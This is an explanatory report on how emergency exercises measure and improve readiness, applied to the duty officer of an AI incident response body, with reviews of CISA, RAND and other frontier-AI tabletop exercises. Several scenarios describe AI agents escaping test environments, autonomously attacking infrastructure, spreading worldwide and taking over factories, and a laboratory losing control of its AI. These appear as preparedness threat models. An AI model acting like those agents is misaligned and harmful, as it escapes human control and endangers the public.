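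Jackson wrote three years after Hurricane Katrina, when the United States had spent billions of dollars on equipment, plans and exercises without knowing how well prepared it was. He thought officials were steering by "the rearview mirror", correcting whatever had gone wrong in the last disaster. Something could always have gone better, so this approach might lead them to spend money on fixing the most visible failures instead of the most important ones. Counting plans and supplies did not help much either, because supplies are useless if nobody can deliver them. He thought exercises gave some insight but could not settle how certain the country should be that it was prepared.

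To assess how reliable a response plan is, analysts can first map the response system and the parts it depends on. They then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely each breakdown is, and judge whether it would stop the response or only slow it down. Finally, they check whether the plan allows for each breakdown. A plan to deliver supplies by a single road, for instance, is less reliable than one with several routes. Jackson, Faith and Willis (2010), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations*, developed this method into a four-step process based on reliability engineering and risk analysis. They also tried it on after-action reports from real incidents, to show that such reports could supply data about past performance.

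Analysis of the duty officer's reliability might begin with the only person who can order a shutdown. If he is on a plane 3% of the year and has no deputy, practice cannot raise the officer's reliability above 97%. Drills would take a long time to reveal this, since he would probably be free for most of them, but checking his calendar would take only a few minutes. Appointing a deputy also takes few resources, and Jackson thought that modest investments could sometimes remove major threats to reliability.

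The method depends on people thinking of the breakdowns, so Perrow's objection about unforeseen failures applies to it too. The probabilities may also be guesses, and Jackson accepts that they will often be hard to quantify. Exercises can help with both problems. Thirty calls to the laboratory's night number give a much better estimate of how often someone answers than an expert's opinion, and a confusing exercise may expose a breakdown that was missing from the list. The analysis can then cover the parts that are too rare or too dangerous to test.

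### What can distort the score

Even a large number of drills will overstate readiness if they are easier than real incidents. People usually know when an exercise will take place, and under FEMA's doctrine participants receive a document with its objectives and scope, though not its scenario. An officer who knows she will be assessed on Tuesday may reread the playbook on Monday. Her score could then overstate what she can do on an ordinary night, which is what the body needs to know.

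Managers can instead hold the drill on a random night within a given month. If they also keep some announced drills, they can compare the two sets of scores to roughly estimate how much the warning helps. They still have to mark every message as part of an exercise so that the laboratory does not shut down a real system. The officer will know within seconds that no harm is coming, so the stress will never quite match that of a real call.

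Scripts are another source of error. If a participant misses an expected step, controllers can prompt her with what FEMA calls a contingency inject. This keeps a large exercise moving, but an assessor has to score her first attempt, not the prompted one. FEMA also lets one person act as both controller and evaluator when staff are short, and that person may prompt an officer and then mark her as though she had remembered. A script that all the staff have seen before is worse, because they may just learn the answers.

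Evaluators can disagree about what they saw. NRC considered using the number of drill objectives that staff met as a measure, but rejected it partly because judgments about whether staff had met an objective were subjective and varied between sites. Lenient evaluators can also inflate scores. An officer who succeeds 90% of the time will score 95% if the evaluator overlooks half of her failures.

Two evaluators can check each other by marking the same recording separately, but they may often agree by chance. If each passed 90% of officers at random, they would agree 82% of the time, because both would pass most people. Agreement of 85% would be hardly better than chance. Replacing "notified partners effectively" with "told the laboratory, the cloud provider and CISA by 2:20" helps by leaving evaluators less to judge.

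Some evaluators also have an interest in the result. Plants largely assess their own drills for the NRC's indicator, although inspectors check their critiques. Under FEMA's doctrine, senior leaders review the draft after-action report, and participating organisations then meet to agree on its findings. This helps when they are choosing corrections, since people are more likely to carry out corrections they have accepted, but it is risky to let them negotiate a finding that one of them was too slow. Finalising the scores before the meeting can reduce that risk.

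Finally, organisers often ask participants how the exercise went. FEMA notes that feedback forms are easy to use but the answers vary in quality. Confidence is also a poor measure of performance, as the Manchester inquiry found when it heard Inspector Sexton's account of his own actions that night.

Managers can still learn from an officer's confidence if they compare it with her results. Before each drill, she could estimate her chance of meeting every time limit. If she usually says 90% but succeeds 60% of the time, she is overconfident and may be slow to ask for help during a real incident.

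### Counting exercises instead

Using exercises to measure readiness is much harder than counting them, and some organisations do not decide beforehand what they want to learn. Brian Donohue, a researcher at Daylight Security, told Hurley that many people hold a tabletop exercise because they heard it was a good idea, and end up "playing infosec Dungeons and Dragons". The incident response company CYGNVS recommends setting criteria in advance, such as response times and whether participants escalate to the right people. This advice is sound, although the company sells a product for managing incidents.

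The NRC refused to use the amount of emergency training as an indicator because completing training does not ensure good performance. A count of exercises can mislead in the same way. Greater Manchester Police would have scored very well on such a count before the arena bombing, but did not respond well to it.

International comparisons of AI governance have to rely on what governments make public. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators and defined readiness by arrangements that outsiders can verify, such as laws, institutions and reporting systems. They found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and cross-border exercises. Fewer than 30% of the countries (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near-misses.

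These findings are useful for seeing what governments have set up, but Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn against treating them as a ranking. Outsiders can usually learn that a country held an exercise, but not how well its staff performed. A country with one well-publicised tabletop exercise might therefore look more prepared than one whose officers pass an unannounced drill every week without publicity.

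Governments could close part of this gap by publishing two figures modelled on the nuclear indicators: the share of drills in which staff completed every task on time, and the share of duty staff who had taken part in a drill in the past two years. A government worried about showing attackers which shift is weakest could give the detailed scores to an independent auditor and publish only the totals. The NRC keeps its own results for plant security secret for a similar reason.

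## Whether exercises improve the response to real emergencies

A high drill score matters only if the staff who earn it also do better in a real emergency, and researchers have rarely been able to check whether they do. The United States has spent well over $20 billion on preparing for health emergencies since 2002. Yet *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* reports that there are plenty of anecdotes about improved responses but little systematic data for comparing programmes. Large emergencies are too rare for most statistical methods.

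Researchers therefore tend to ask participants whether they feel better prepared, test what they know, or watch them in another simulation, all of which are easier to do. A government pays for exercises so that, for example, an AI duty officer will get real agents stopped sooner. If she is quicker in the next drill to reach the person who can order a shutdown, that is some evidence that she will. Knowing whom to call is weaker evidence, because she could still wait too long to call him, and feeling surer of herself is the weakest.

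### Confidence and knowledge

Participants usually like exercises. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports that after a pandemic tabletop exercise, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared for a future health emergency. They may have been right, but no emergency had yet tested them, and people who have just spent a day on an exercise have some motive to consider it worthwhile.

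*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps, which is the part that matters most to planners. Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic. That is closer to evidence about real performance, but it is still the countries' own account.

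In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues reviewed the research on health emergency exercises and found growing evidence of benefits immediately afterwards, but little evidence about the response to real incidents. A later review, *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 86 studies from the 2017 review and 353 new search results, and included the 15 that met its criteria. One of the 15 describes lessons from 31 tabletop exercises that RAND ran with American health departments, drawing on participants' self-evaluations, after-action reports and similar documents. It gives planners a good deal of information about running a tabletop exercise, but doesn't show whether those departments handled their next outbreak any better.

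Evidence that exercises improve knowledge is more useful than evidence about confidence, since some responses fail because staff lack knowledge. But a briefing might teach the same facts, so a study that compares people before and after an exercise cannot show whether the exercise was necessary.

### What a debrief adds

Research on simulated performance is much stronger, though a large part of it concerns the debrief, in which participants go over what they did. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples covering 2,136 individuals and teams. They counted a conversation as a debrief only if participants took part actively, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information, and aimed to learn rather than judge.

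On average, debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve, an average performer who has debriefs would beat about 75% of people who don't, instead of 50%. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this an improvement of about 25%, which matches the gain in percentile points and does not mean that a 60-minute task now takes 45 minutes.

Three samples had unusually large effects, and removing them changes some of the results considerably:

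| Samples included | Number | Effect (d) | Effect without the three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Real tasks | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Team debriefs about teamwork, judged by team performance | 10 | 1.20 | 0.55 |

The last row most resembles a response body, but its very large effect depends on two of the ten samples. An effect of about 0.55 is still large for conversations that averaged 18 minutes.

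Debriefs appeared to help more when performance was rated subjectively, with an average effect of 1.07, against 0.58 in studies that used objective measures such as simulator records. Many studies also lacked random assignment, and 29 of the 46 samples compared people only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain could have come from repeating the task. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli reply that samples with a separate control group showed an effect at least as large. The Australian Catholic University gave a modest quality rating to a meta-analysis of 31 debriefing studies, apparently Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's, because the studies varied in quality and their results differed widely.

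*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) combined 61 studies of 915 teams and 3,499 individuals and found an even larger effect, d = 0.79. However, its measure was broader, including attitudes such as satisfaction and confidence as well as knowledge, teamwork and task performance (QIC-WD, *After-Action Reviews*, 2021). QIC-WD adds that most of the rigorous studies took place in training rather than at work.

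The two analyses differ on who should lead a debrief. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found that debriefs with a facilitator worked about three times as well as those without, but only two samples had no facilitator. Keiser and Arthur, who analyzed more studies, found that teams did best when they led their own debriefs. A response body that cannot afford a consultant therefore has little reason to put off a debrief. Keiser and Arthur also found that objective records of the event helped, so the officer should have the call recording and the logs at hand. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found almost no benefit from video and similar aids, but a recording would at least settle arguments about who called whom and when.

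These studies are good evidence for discussing a performance afterwards, but weaker evidence for holding exercises. Most of them compared people who discussed their performance with people who did not, or with their own earlier results, rather than comparing people who had exercised with people who had not. A debrief can be useful without an exercise, for example after a laboratory's agents breach a limit or a duty officer handles a false alarm.

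Research on teamwork training fills part of the gap. The Association for Psychological Science's *How To Build A Better Team* describes a meta-analysis of 39 training programmes with more than 8,000 participants, led by the psychologist Desmond McEwan. It found that the training does seem to improve team performance. This supports the claim that people can learn to work together, but it doesn't show whether a duty officer has to practise with the laboratory's own staff or could learn most of it with anyone.

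### When the emergency looks different

Staff can do well in repeated simulations because they have learned what simulations are like. In 2013, Steve Casner and two colleagues gave airline pilots emergencies they had already trained for, such as a stall or an engine failure. The pilots responded well when the emergencies were presented as they had been in training, but when the emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots took longer to respond and some had trouble applying procedures they had learned. Researchers call such skills "brittle" because they may fail in a real emergency even though they hold up in a predictable test.

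In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and five colleagues (2018) tested unpredictable, varied practice as a remedy. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 practice runs with an engine or rudder failure, in a simulator that behaved like a light twin-propeller aircraft. Ten of them practised one type of failure repeatedly before moving to the next, and knew beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in mixed order, with changes in the wind, the timing and the side affected. The researchers explained each failure after these pilots' first attempt, then let them try again.

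All 20 pilots then took off from a short runway at a different airport, with trees at the end. One engine slowly lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised handling uneven thrust, but nobody had shown them how to land in that condition. The pilots with varied practice understood the problem better and performed better. They used the throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018).

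The experiment also tested pilots on a surprise unrelated to the practice, a faulty airspeed indicator, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Varied practice seems to have helped pilots recognise a problem they had studied when it appeared in a new form, without making them better at handling surprises in general. With ten pilots in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference, so this is only weak evidence against a general benefit. Still, the result fits the worry that rehearsing several AI incidents may not prepare an officer for one that nobody imagined.

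Assignment in the study was also not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience. The pilots took the final test in the same session as the practice, so the study does not show how much they would have remembered a month later.

Planners could still copy the design cheaply. Suppose they want officers to learn to cut off AI agents' access and save the evidence before trying to explain what happened. In the first scenario, a laboratory engineer calls an officer to report that agents have left their test environment. The evaluator explains what the officer missed, and the officer immediately gets a second call, from a cloud provider that has seen odd traffic and doesn't know whose agents are causing it. In the next session, the caller is a hospital, and the cause is a human hacker. The details change each time, so the officer has to work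 out which features matter.

Varied practice can look less effective during training. In Landman's study, the group with varied practice took longer than the other group to identify failures during practice but did better in the surprise test. A manager who compared two such courses by officers' times during training would have chosen the wrong one. A proper comparison requires testing both groups on a scenario that neither has seen.

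### How quickly the benefit fades

The officer also has to remember what she learned until an incident happens. Winfred Arthur led a 1998 meta-analysis of skill loss that drew on 53 articles. After more than a year without practice, people performed on average 1.4 standard deviations below their level at the end of training. If scores followed a bell curve, someone who was average when training ended would have fallen to about the 8th percentile of the group's scores at that time. People lost mental skills faster than physical ones, and accuracy faster than speed.

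Most of a duty officer's work is mental, and she needs to be accurate. Many of the studies used laboratory tasks, though, and people may forget an arbitrary task faster than one that is part of their job. She also practices some of her skills on ordinary nights, when she answers the phone and takes notes. She is most likely to forget the tasks that come up only in a serious incident, such as getting an order to stop a whole laboratory's agents.

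Casner (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, found a similar division among pilots who relied on automation. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but whether they kept the thinking skills needed to fly by hand seemed to depend on how actively they supervised the automation. This is a reason for an officer whose systems stop agents automatically to do more than watch. When an alert comes in, she could note what she would have stopped before checking what the system stopped.

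Neither study gives an ideal interval between exercises. England's health service requires hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a live exercise and a command post exercise every three years. A nurse who is off duty during a live exercise could go six years without one. If a quarter of a response body's staff leave each year, only about 42% of those who took part in an exercise will still be there three years later.

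Short, frequent drills on the rare tasks would deal with most of this, and a yearly exercise with outside partners could cover the rest. To find out more precisely how often to drill, a manager can randomly assign officers to be retested after one, three or six months. The right interval is a little shorter than the one after which officers begin to miss their time limits.

### Hospitals on the night of the Manchester bombing

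Occasionally, an exercise comes shortly before the kind of emergency it was meant to prepare for. In March 2017, two months before the Manchester Arena bombing, the city's health services held two exercises. Exercise Elsa was a one-day tabletop exercise for 108 people, mainly commanders, with about 400 imaginary casualties. A week later, in Exercise Socrates, staff practised in real time how they would distribute and treat 187 casualties from a suicide bombing and gun attack at Manchester airport. Both exercises used a new plan, still in development, that set in advance how many patients each hospital would receive.

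*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed health workers who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Most of the replies, 79 of 86, came from people who had responded in Manchester. Of the 86, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their training as better preparation than staff who had not, by about 0.7 standard deviations. This was the only significant difference among 18 ratings, but with a p-value of 0.001 it was probably not due to chance. Staff who had taken part in exercises rated their own performance on the night at 4.06 on average, compared with 3.94 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two groups also gave similar ratings for how well their organisations had coordinated and communicated.

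This result is only weak evidence against exercises, because the survey was a poor test of whether they work. With groups this small, the researchers could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.6 standard deviations. In the group that had missed the recent exercises, 46% of those who answered had practised their major incident plan at some point in the previous three years. The two groups also worked side by side. One consultant said that colleagues were glad he or she was there because "you knew what you were doing". If people who had exercised helped everyone else perform better, a comparison within the same hospitals would hide the benefit.

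Interviews with 21 of the Manchester staff offer better evidence, because some named a decision that an exercise had changed. One had learned to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and did so that night. Staff sent patients through one emergency department in a single direction, as they had in the exercise. Others described fixing problems with blood supplies that the exercise had exposed. These accounts are specific enough to believe, although staff who thought the exercises were useless may have been less likely to volunteer.

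The largest change was to the plan. The Socrates exercise had made managers confident that the hospitals could cope with the number of patients allotted to them, so they decided to use the unfinished plan on the night. Ambulance controllers therefore did not have to ring each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. CREST's *Terrorism-Related Simulations* quotes British government guidance that planners cannot rely on a plan until an exercise has shown that it works, and Socrates seems to have shown this. Everyone who followed the plan then benefited, including people who had never attended the exercise.

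Staff also valued the two exercises differently. Of the 28 who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response. Of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop exercise, only 5 said the same of it, and 3 of those 5 had attended both. This suggests that practising the job helps more than discussing it, but the numbers are small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, whose work that night was different.

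The evidence that exercises improved the response is weaker than the "strong objective evidence" Skryabina and colleagues claim. Their data are people's own reports, they did not compare patients' outcomes, and three of the five researchers worked in emergency response at Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted if the attack had come later. One interviewee panicked for a couple of minutes, found the card listing their tasks, and then "fell into training mode". When asked to imagine that six months had passed since the exercise, the same person was not sure it would have gone as well.

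ISRM's *Multi-Agency Response* notes that Lord Kerslake, in his independent review, judged much of the emergency response effective. His judgment is a useful check on the staff's own view of their work, but it cannot show how much of the success came from exercises and how much from surgeons who treat serious injuries every week. A duty officer at an AI response body would have much less daily experience. She might gain more from an exercise than a surgeon does, or she might gain less because she lacks the basic skills that made a single day of practice so useful in Manchester.

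### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity would be a better guide to AI incidents than medicine, because its responders do similar work. It also has enough incidents to study, since a large company may have to deal with a stolen password or an infected laptop every week. But good evidence that exercises improve responses to real cyber incidents is hard to find.

Security vendors and insurers often point out that companies with tested response plans lose less money when attackers get in. This proves little about exercises, because well-run companies may both hold more exercises and lose less for other reasons. Suppose that exercises have no effect. A hundred well-run companies lose $1 million per breach, and 80 of them hold exercises. A hundred badly run companies lose $3 million per breach, and 20 of them hold exercises. The companies with exercises will lose $1.4 million per breach on average, and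 those without will lose $2.6 million. A vendor could truthfully report this $1.2 million difference, even though all of it would come from how well the companies are run.

Experiments avoid this problem but can be very small. AgentBnB, a browser version of an incident response card game, uses language models as the participant's teammates. Its 2025 pilot had four participants, all graduate students, who said they were more likely to use it than the physical cards. The preferences of four people cannot show whether the game would help anyone contain an attack faster.

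An industry association could run a much better study without staging attacks. It could recruit 40 companies that want to start holding exercises, randomly choose 20 to start now, and ask the rest to wait a year. Researchers would compare how long the two groups took to contain ordinary incidents. Random selection would prevent well-run companies from collecting in one group. If the companies that held exercises contained incidents faster, the result would provide evidence from real incidents, which the field needs, but it would not show that exercises help in a catastrophe.

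### Lessons that nobody used

An exercise can identify what will go wrong and still not improve the response. In July 2004, federal, state and local officials in Louisiana spent several days planning for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that sent water over the levees of New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. A committee of the US House of Representatives concluded in its 2006 report, *A Failure of Initiative*, that officials had not finished applying the lessons of Pam. A lack of money had delayed follow-up work, and some plans were still incomplete when Katrina arrived.

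Britain had a similar experience with Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic in October 2016. Its report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. Participants doubted, among other things, that social care could support the patients hospitals would need to discharge. COVID-19 reached Britain a little over three years later. The first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in 2024, found that the government had not learned enough from past exercises and disease outbreaks. Officials had paused some pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

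In both cases, the exercises taught officials something true and important that they might not have learned any other way. But the value of the exercises depended on money and attention that had to come from elsewhere. Skryabina and colleagues note that health organisations repeatedly identify the same lessons from exercises and real incidents, which suggests that these lessons often don't lead to improvements.

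They distinguish two levels of learning that help to explain this. In single-loop learning, an organisation corrects a specific fault, as when a response body moves "save the logs" to the first page of its playbook. In double-loop learning, it also questions the assumptions and policies behind the fault, and might begin by asking why one officer has to handle the whole call alone. Britain needed both after Cygnus because it had planned mainly for influenza. Officials could have corrected every fault in the flu plan and still have been poorly prepared to stop a coronavirus from spreading.

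Manchester's hospitals mostly needed single-loop learning. One person interviewed by Skryabina and colleagues described the faults their team had corrected after the exercise as basic and "easy to fix", and the staff who found them could fix them within weeks. Relieving the city police's overloaded duty officer, by contrast, would have meant reassigning duties across the force. The Pam and Cygnus exercises exposed problems that needed funding and cooperation between governments or departments. An exercise is therefore more likely to improve a real response if someone taking part has the power to fix the problems it finds. An AI response body should therefore invite the person who controls the budget, or at least get that person to agree beforehand to read the report and respond to it.

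## What exercises on frontier AI have found

Most exercises on frontier AI have looked for problems for someone in government to fix. Nearly all those with published results were tabletop exercises. Their results are good evidence of which plans, powers and tools governments lack, but much weaker evidence of how trained staff would perform or how much practice would help.

### CISA's two exercises and its playbook

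On June 13, 2024, CISA held what it calls the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. They came from agencies such as the FBI and the NSA and from 15 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, while cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*.

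The participants worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system, in three parts. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) calls standard practice. CISA has since offered scenarios for other organisations to use on its page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. An executive at Palo Alto Networks, a security company that took part, said the group would simulate the compromise of a critical AI system. The AI was therefore the target, and an exercise of this kind is of little use to a duty officer dealing with a laboratory's own agents.

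Much of the discussion covered basics, such as what counts as an AI-related incident and what information companies and government should share. Clayton Romans, a CISA official who helped lead the work, told CyberScoop that part of the aim was to establish a "lexicon" with companies that had not worked with the agency before. That was a sensible use of a first meeting, but it gave participants little practice, because 50 people sharing four hours have less than five minutes each to speak, even without briefings.

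Several companies praised the exercise in CISA's announcement the next day. The head of HiddenLayer called such simulations "an invaluable training ground" for security teams. HiddenLayer and some of the other companies quoted sell security for AI systems. None of the companies quoted mentioned anything that participants could do after the exercise that they could not do before.

Later in 2024, CISA held a second exercise, hosted by the AI company Scale AI. AI companies and critical infrastructure organisations that were adopting AI tested a draft playbook there. CISA says about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined, so the second was probably about twice the size of the first. CISA published the playbook in January 2025.

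In June 2024, CISA called the playbook the "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook" and expected it to help government, industry and foreign partners coordinate their response to incidents. The published version, the "AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook", explains how partners can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. This seems narrower, although sharing information was among the aims of the exercises from the start. A duty officer could use the playbook to decide what to tell CISA, but would need something else to get a laboratory's AI agents stopped.

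It is harder to say which changes came from the exercises. CISA credits them with refining the playbook but doesn't identify any passage they changed. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* claims that the second exercise ensured the playbook was practical and matched real challenges, but it gives no example either. Even so, testing the draft before publishing it was good practice and went further than most AI exercises have. The obvious next test would be to see whether people who attended neither exercise could use the playbook.

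### An attack from an unknown source

RAND has published far more about what its participants said. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which participants played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. RAND ran the scenario four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. Each run lasted two hours, and participants did not have to prepare.

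The exercise begins after a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The group discusses what to recommend to the president. The second half is set a week later, after investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and started taking over factories, and they have not communicated with anyone.

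Participants badly wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible. If China was responsible, they would treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they would quickly need China's help to lock down networks. A president could hardly mobilise against China while asking it for close cooperation. In all four runs, several people suggested that the government invest in working out faster who was behind an AI-enabled attack.

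They also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term "no-regret" is slightly too strong, since a hospital may depend on a data centre that officials isolate. But the approach also suits the duty officer, who has to act before she knows the cause.

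Every group doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown of the machines at risk. Participants would have preferred to shut down only the most dangerous ones, but did not know which those were. When they tried to decide what infrastructure to unplug first, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough. A targeted shutdown would require a record of which machines are in use and an arrangement with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. It might also require physical off switches, because a shutdown command sent over the network might not work on a compromised machine. Two groups discussed how such switches might work and raised concerns about security and civil rights.

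Participants also wanted experts who could examine an AI model during the crisis, work out whose it was, and judge whether it had escaped by accident. This request supports hiring and training staff more than any of their others. They were unsure whether the government should employ these experts or borrow them from AI laboratories, where most of the talent is. Borrowing would be cheaper, but if a laboratory's own agents escaped, it would be lending its best people when it needed them most, and it would be investigating itself.

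Finally, participants wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and thought nobody in the US government had done the thinking needed to write one. One group pointed out that the agents might control much of the telephone network, so officials would need another way to talk to each other. Two groups wanted a strategy for communicating with the public but could not agree on what it should say. Before anyone can write the plan, someone has to settle whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some participants thought they might have to, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

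These findings are more useful as a list of possible gaps than as a measure of which gaps matter most. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former officials. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior, while all 11 people in the fourth were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues do not report the officials' views separately. However, the requests for targeted shutdowns and faster attribution came up in all four runs, including the one made up entirely of officials, so they are better supported than requests that only one or two groups made.

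The design of the exercise also affected the findings. The scenario hid the attacker's identity and prompted participants to discuss it, so attribution understandably seemed important. Their reason for caring about it, that the possible responses were incompatible, is more informative. Notetakers recorded the capabilities and playbooks that participants asked for or that the discussion seemed to imply, and RAND's analysts later reviewed the notes. This is a reasonable way to collect ideas, but participants did not have to budget for the items or choose between them. If a group had all the information it needed and still took an hour to decide, that problem might not have appeared on the list.

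### Officials who could not agree that it was a crisis

RAND Europe later used the same format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Its partners were the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 officials attended each of the three sessions and played members of their country's Cabinet.

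In this scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that made it. In the second half, a competing model appears with similar capabilities, few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it. Ministers could put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first half, but they have now lost that leverage.

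The European officials had no agreed threshold for when AI-enabled attacks become a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. The American groups, by contrast, knew they had a crisis but not who had caused it. The European problem is much easier to solve. Working out who is behind an attack takes experts, equipment and access to other people's networks, whereas officials could agree on a threshold in a few meetings. They might decide, for example, that ministers will meet whenever AI-enabled attacks interrupt emergency services in two cities on the same day.

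Agreeing on a threshold early would also help politically. In the exercise, acting against FlowGPT meant admitting that the government had supported a dangerous product and turning on a company it considered a strategic asset. Ministers in that position have a motive to decide that the attacks are still routine. They would find that harder if they had signed a definition of a crisis a year earlier, when they had nothing to lose by it. Governments would need to revise the definition regularly, because a volume of attacks that looks alarming one year may be ordinary the next.

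The officials also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. The developer supplied this voluntarily and had reasons to play down the danger, so the officials could not judge the risk with confidence. They wanted independent experts to evaluate the model, much as the American groups had wanted rapid analysis. Participants also thought governments could use public funding and contracts to get more information from developers. For instance, a laboratory that wants a government contract might agree to answer the duty officer's questions at night.

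Another gap was that national agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so nobody could decide what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help. Officials were unsure whether to share intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. They found specific advice for the organisations most at risk more useful than a broad public warning or silence.

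The participants in these sessions were closer to the people who would handle a real crisis than most of RAND's American analysts were. But they were officials playing ministers, and they did not have to write the briefing that many of them would prepare in a real crisis for ministers to use in making their decision.

### Acting while the cause is unknown

Another simulation came closer to the duty officer's problem. On April 8, 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University's international affairs school in Washington. People from government, industry, universities and think tanks attended the symposium. Participants heard about the institute's research on AI risks and then played the roles of bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government.

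The teams first received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier laboratory might have lost control of its AI. They then faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence (AI able to match people at most intellectual work). They had to decide how far to trust the intelligence, how to contain the threat, and what they were legally allowed to do.

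The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one exercise participant, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He also doubted that anyone could write one to cover them all. The organisers concluded that existing crisis responses may not cope with the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. They published no record of the teams' decisions or how long they took, so it is hard to tell how strongly the exercise supports that conclusion.

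Huang's remark shows at least that he did not know of a suitable plan. CISA had published its playbook three months earlier, but its advice on sharing information would not have helped his team deal with a laboratory that had lost control. Organisers could test whether plans are missing or just unknown to participants by handing out the existing documents halfway through an exercise. If the teams then made quicker progress, that would suggest they had not known about useful plans, which officials could easily fix.

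In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, uses 60-minute role-play exercises about the failure of an imaginary AI system (Brennen, 2026, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*). In one, which involves no break-in or spreading agents, officials are using a tool that detects deepfakes (video fabricated with AI) to judge a recording with grave geopolitical consequences. A data scientist then discovers that the tool is biased.

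Some exercises should be devoted to ordinary malfunctions. In-Q-Tel examined 169 AI incidents that the media reported between 1988 and 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, with no attacker involved. The figure is a poor guide to incidents with today's agents, because it predates them and includes only failures that became public. But a body that practises only for cyberattacks may be slow to recognise a problem that first appears when a colleague questions a result.

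Brennen reports no results from these sessions. Her most useful advice is for organisations to write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before they start using it. She explains that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. RAND's groups tried to improvise a similar plan when they looked for steps that would be appropriate whoever the attacker was.

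For the laboratory that calls the duty officer at two in the morning, such a plan might be to cut the agents' network access at once, keep a copy in a sealed environment for study, and let only a named person restore the service. Brennen also wants an organisation's policy to give guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", or when to keep watching a system and when to stop it. Watching agents for another hour might show where else they have been, but it also leaves them running for that hour. The officer should have thought through that trade-off before the call.

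### The laboratories' private exercises

Laboratories also run exercises that outsiders hear little about. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios in October 2026, reported that top executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophe. They expect the most likely catastrophe to be a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water.

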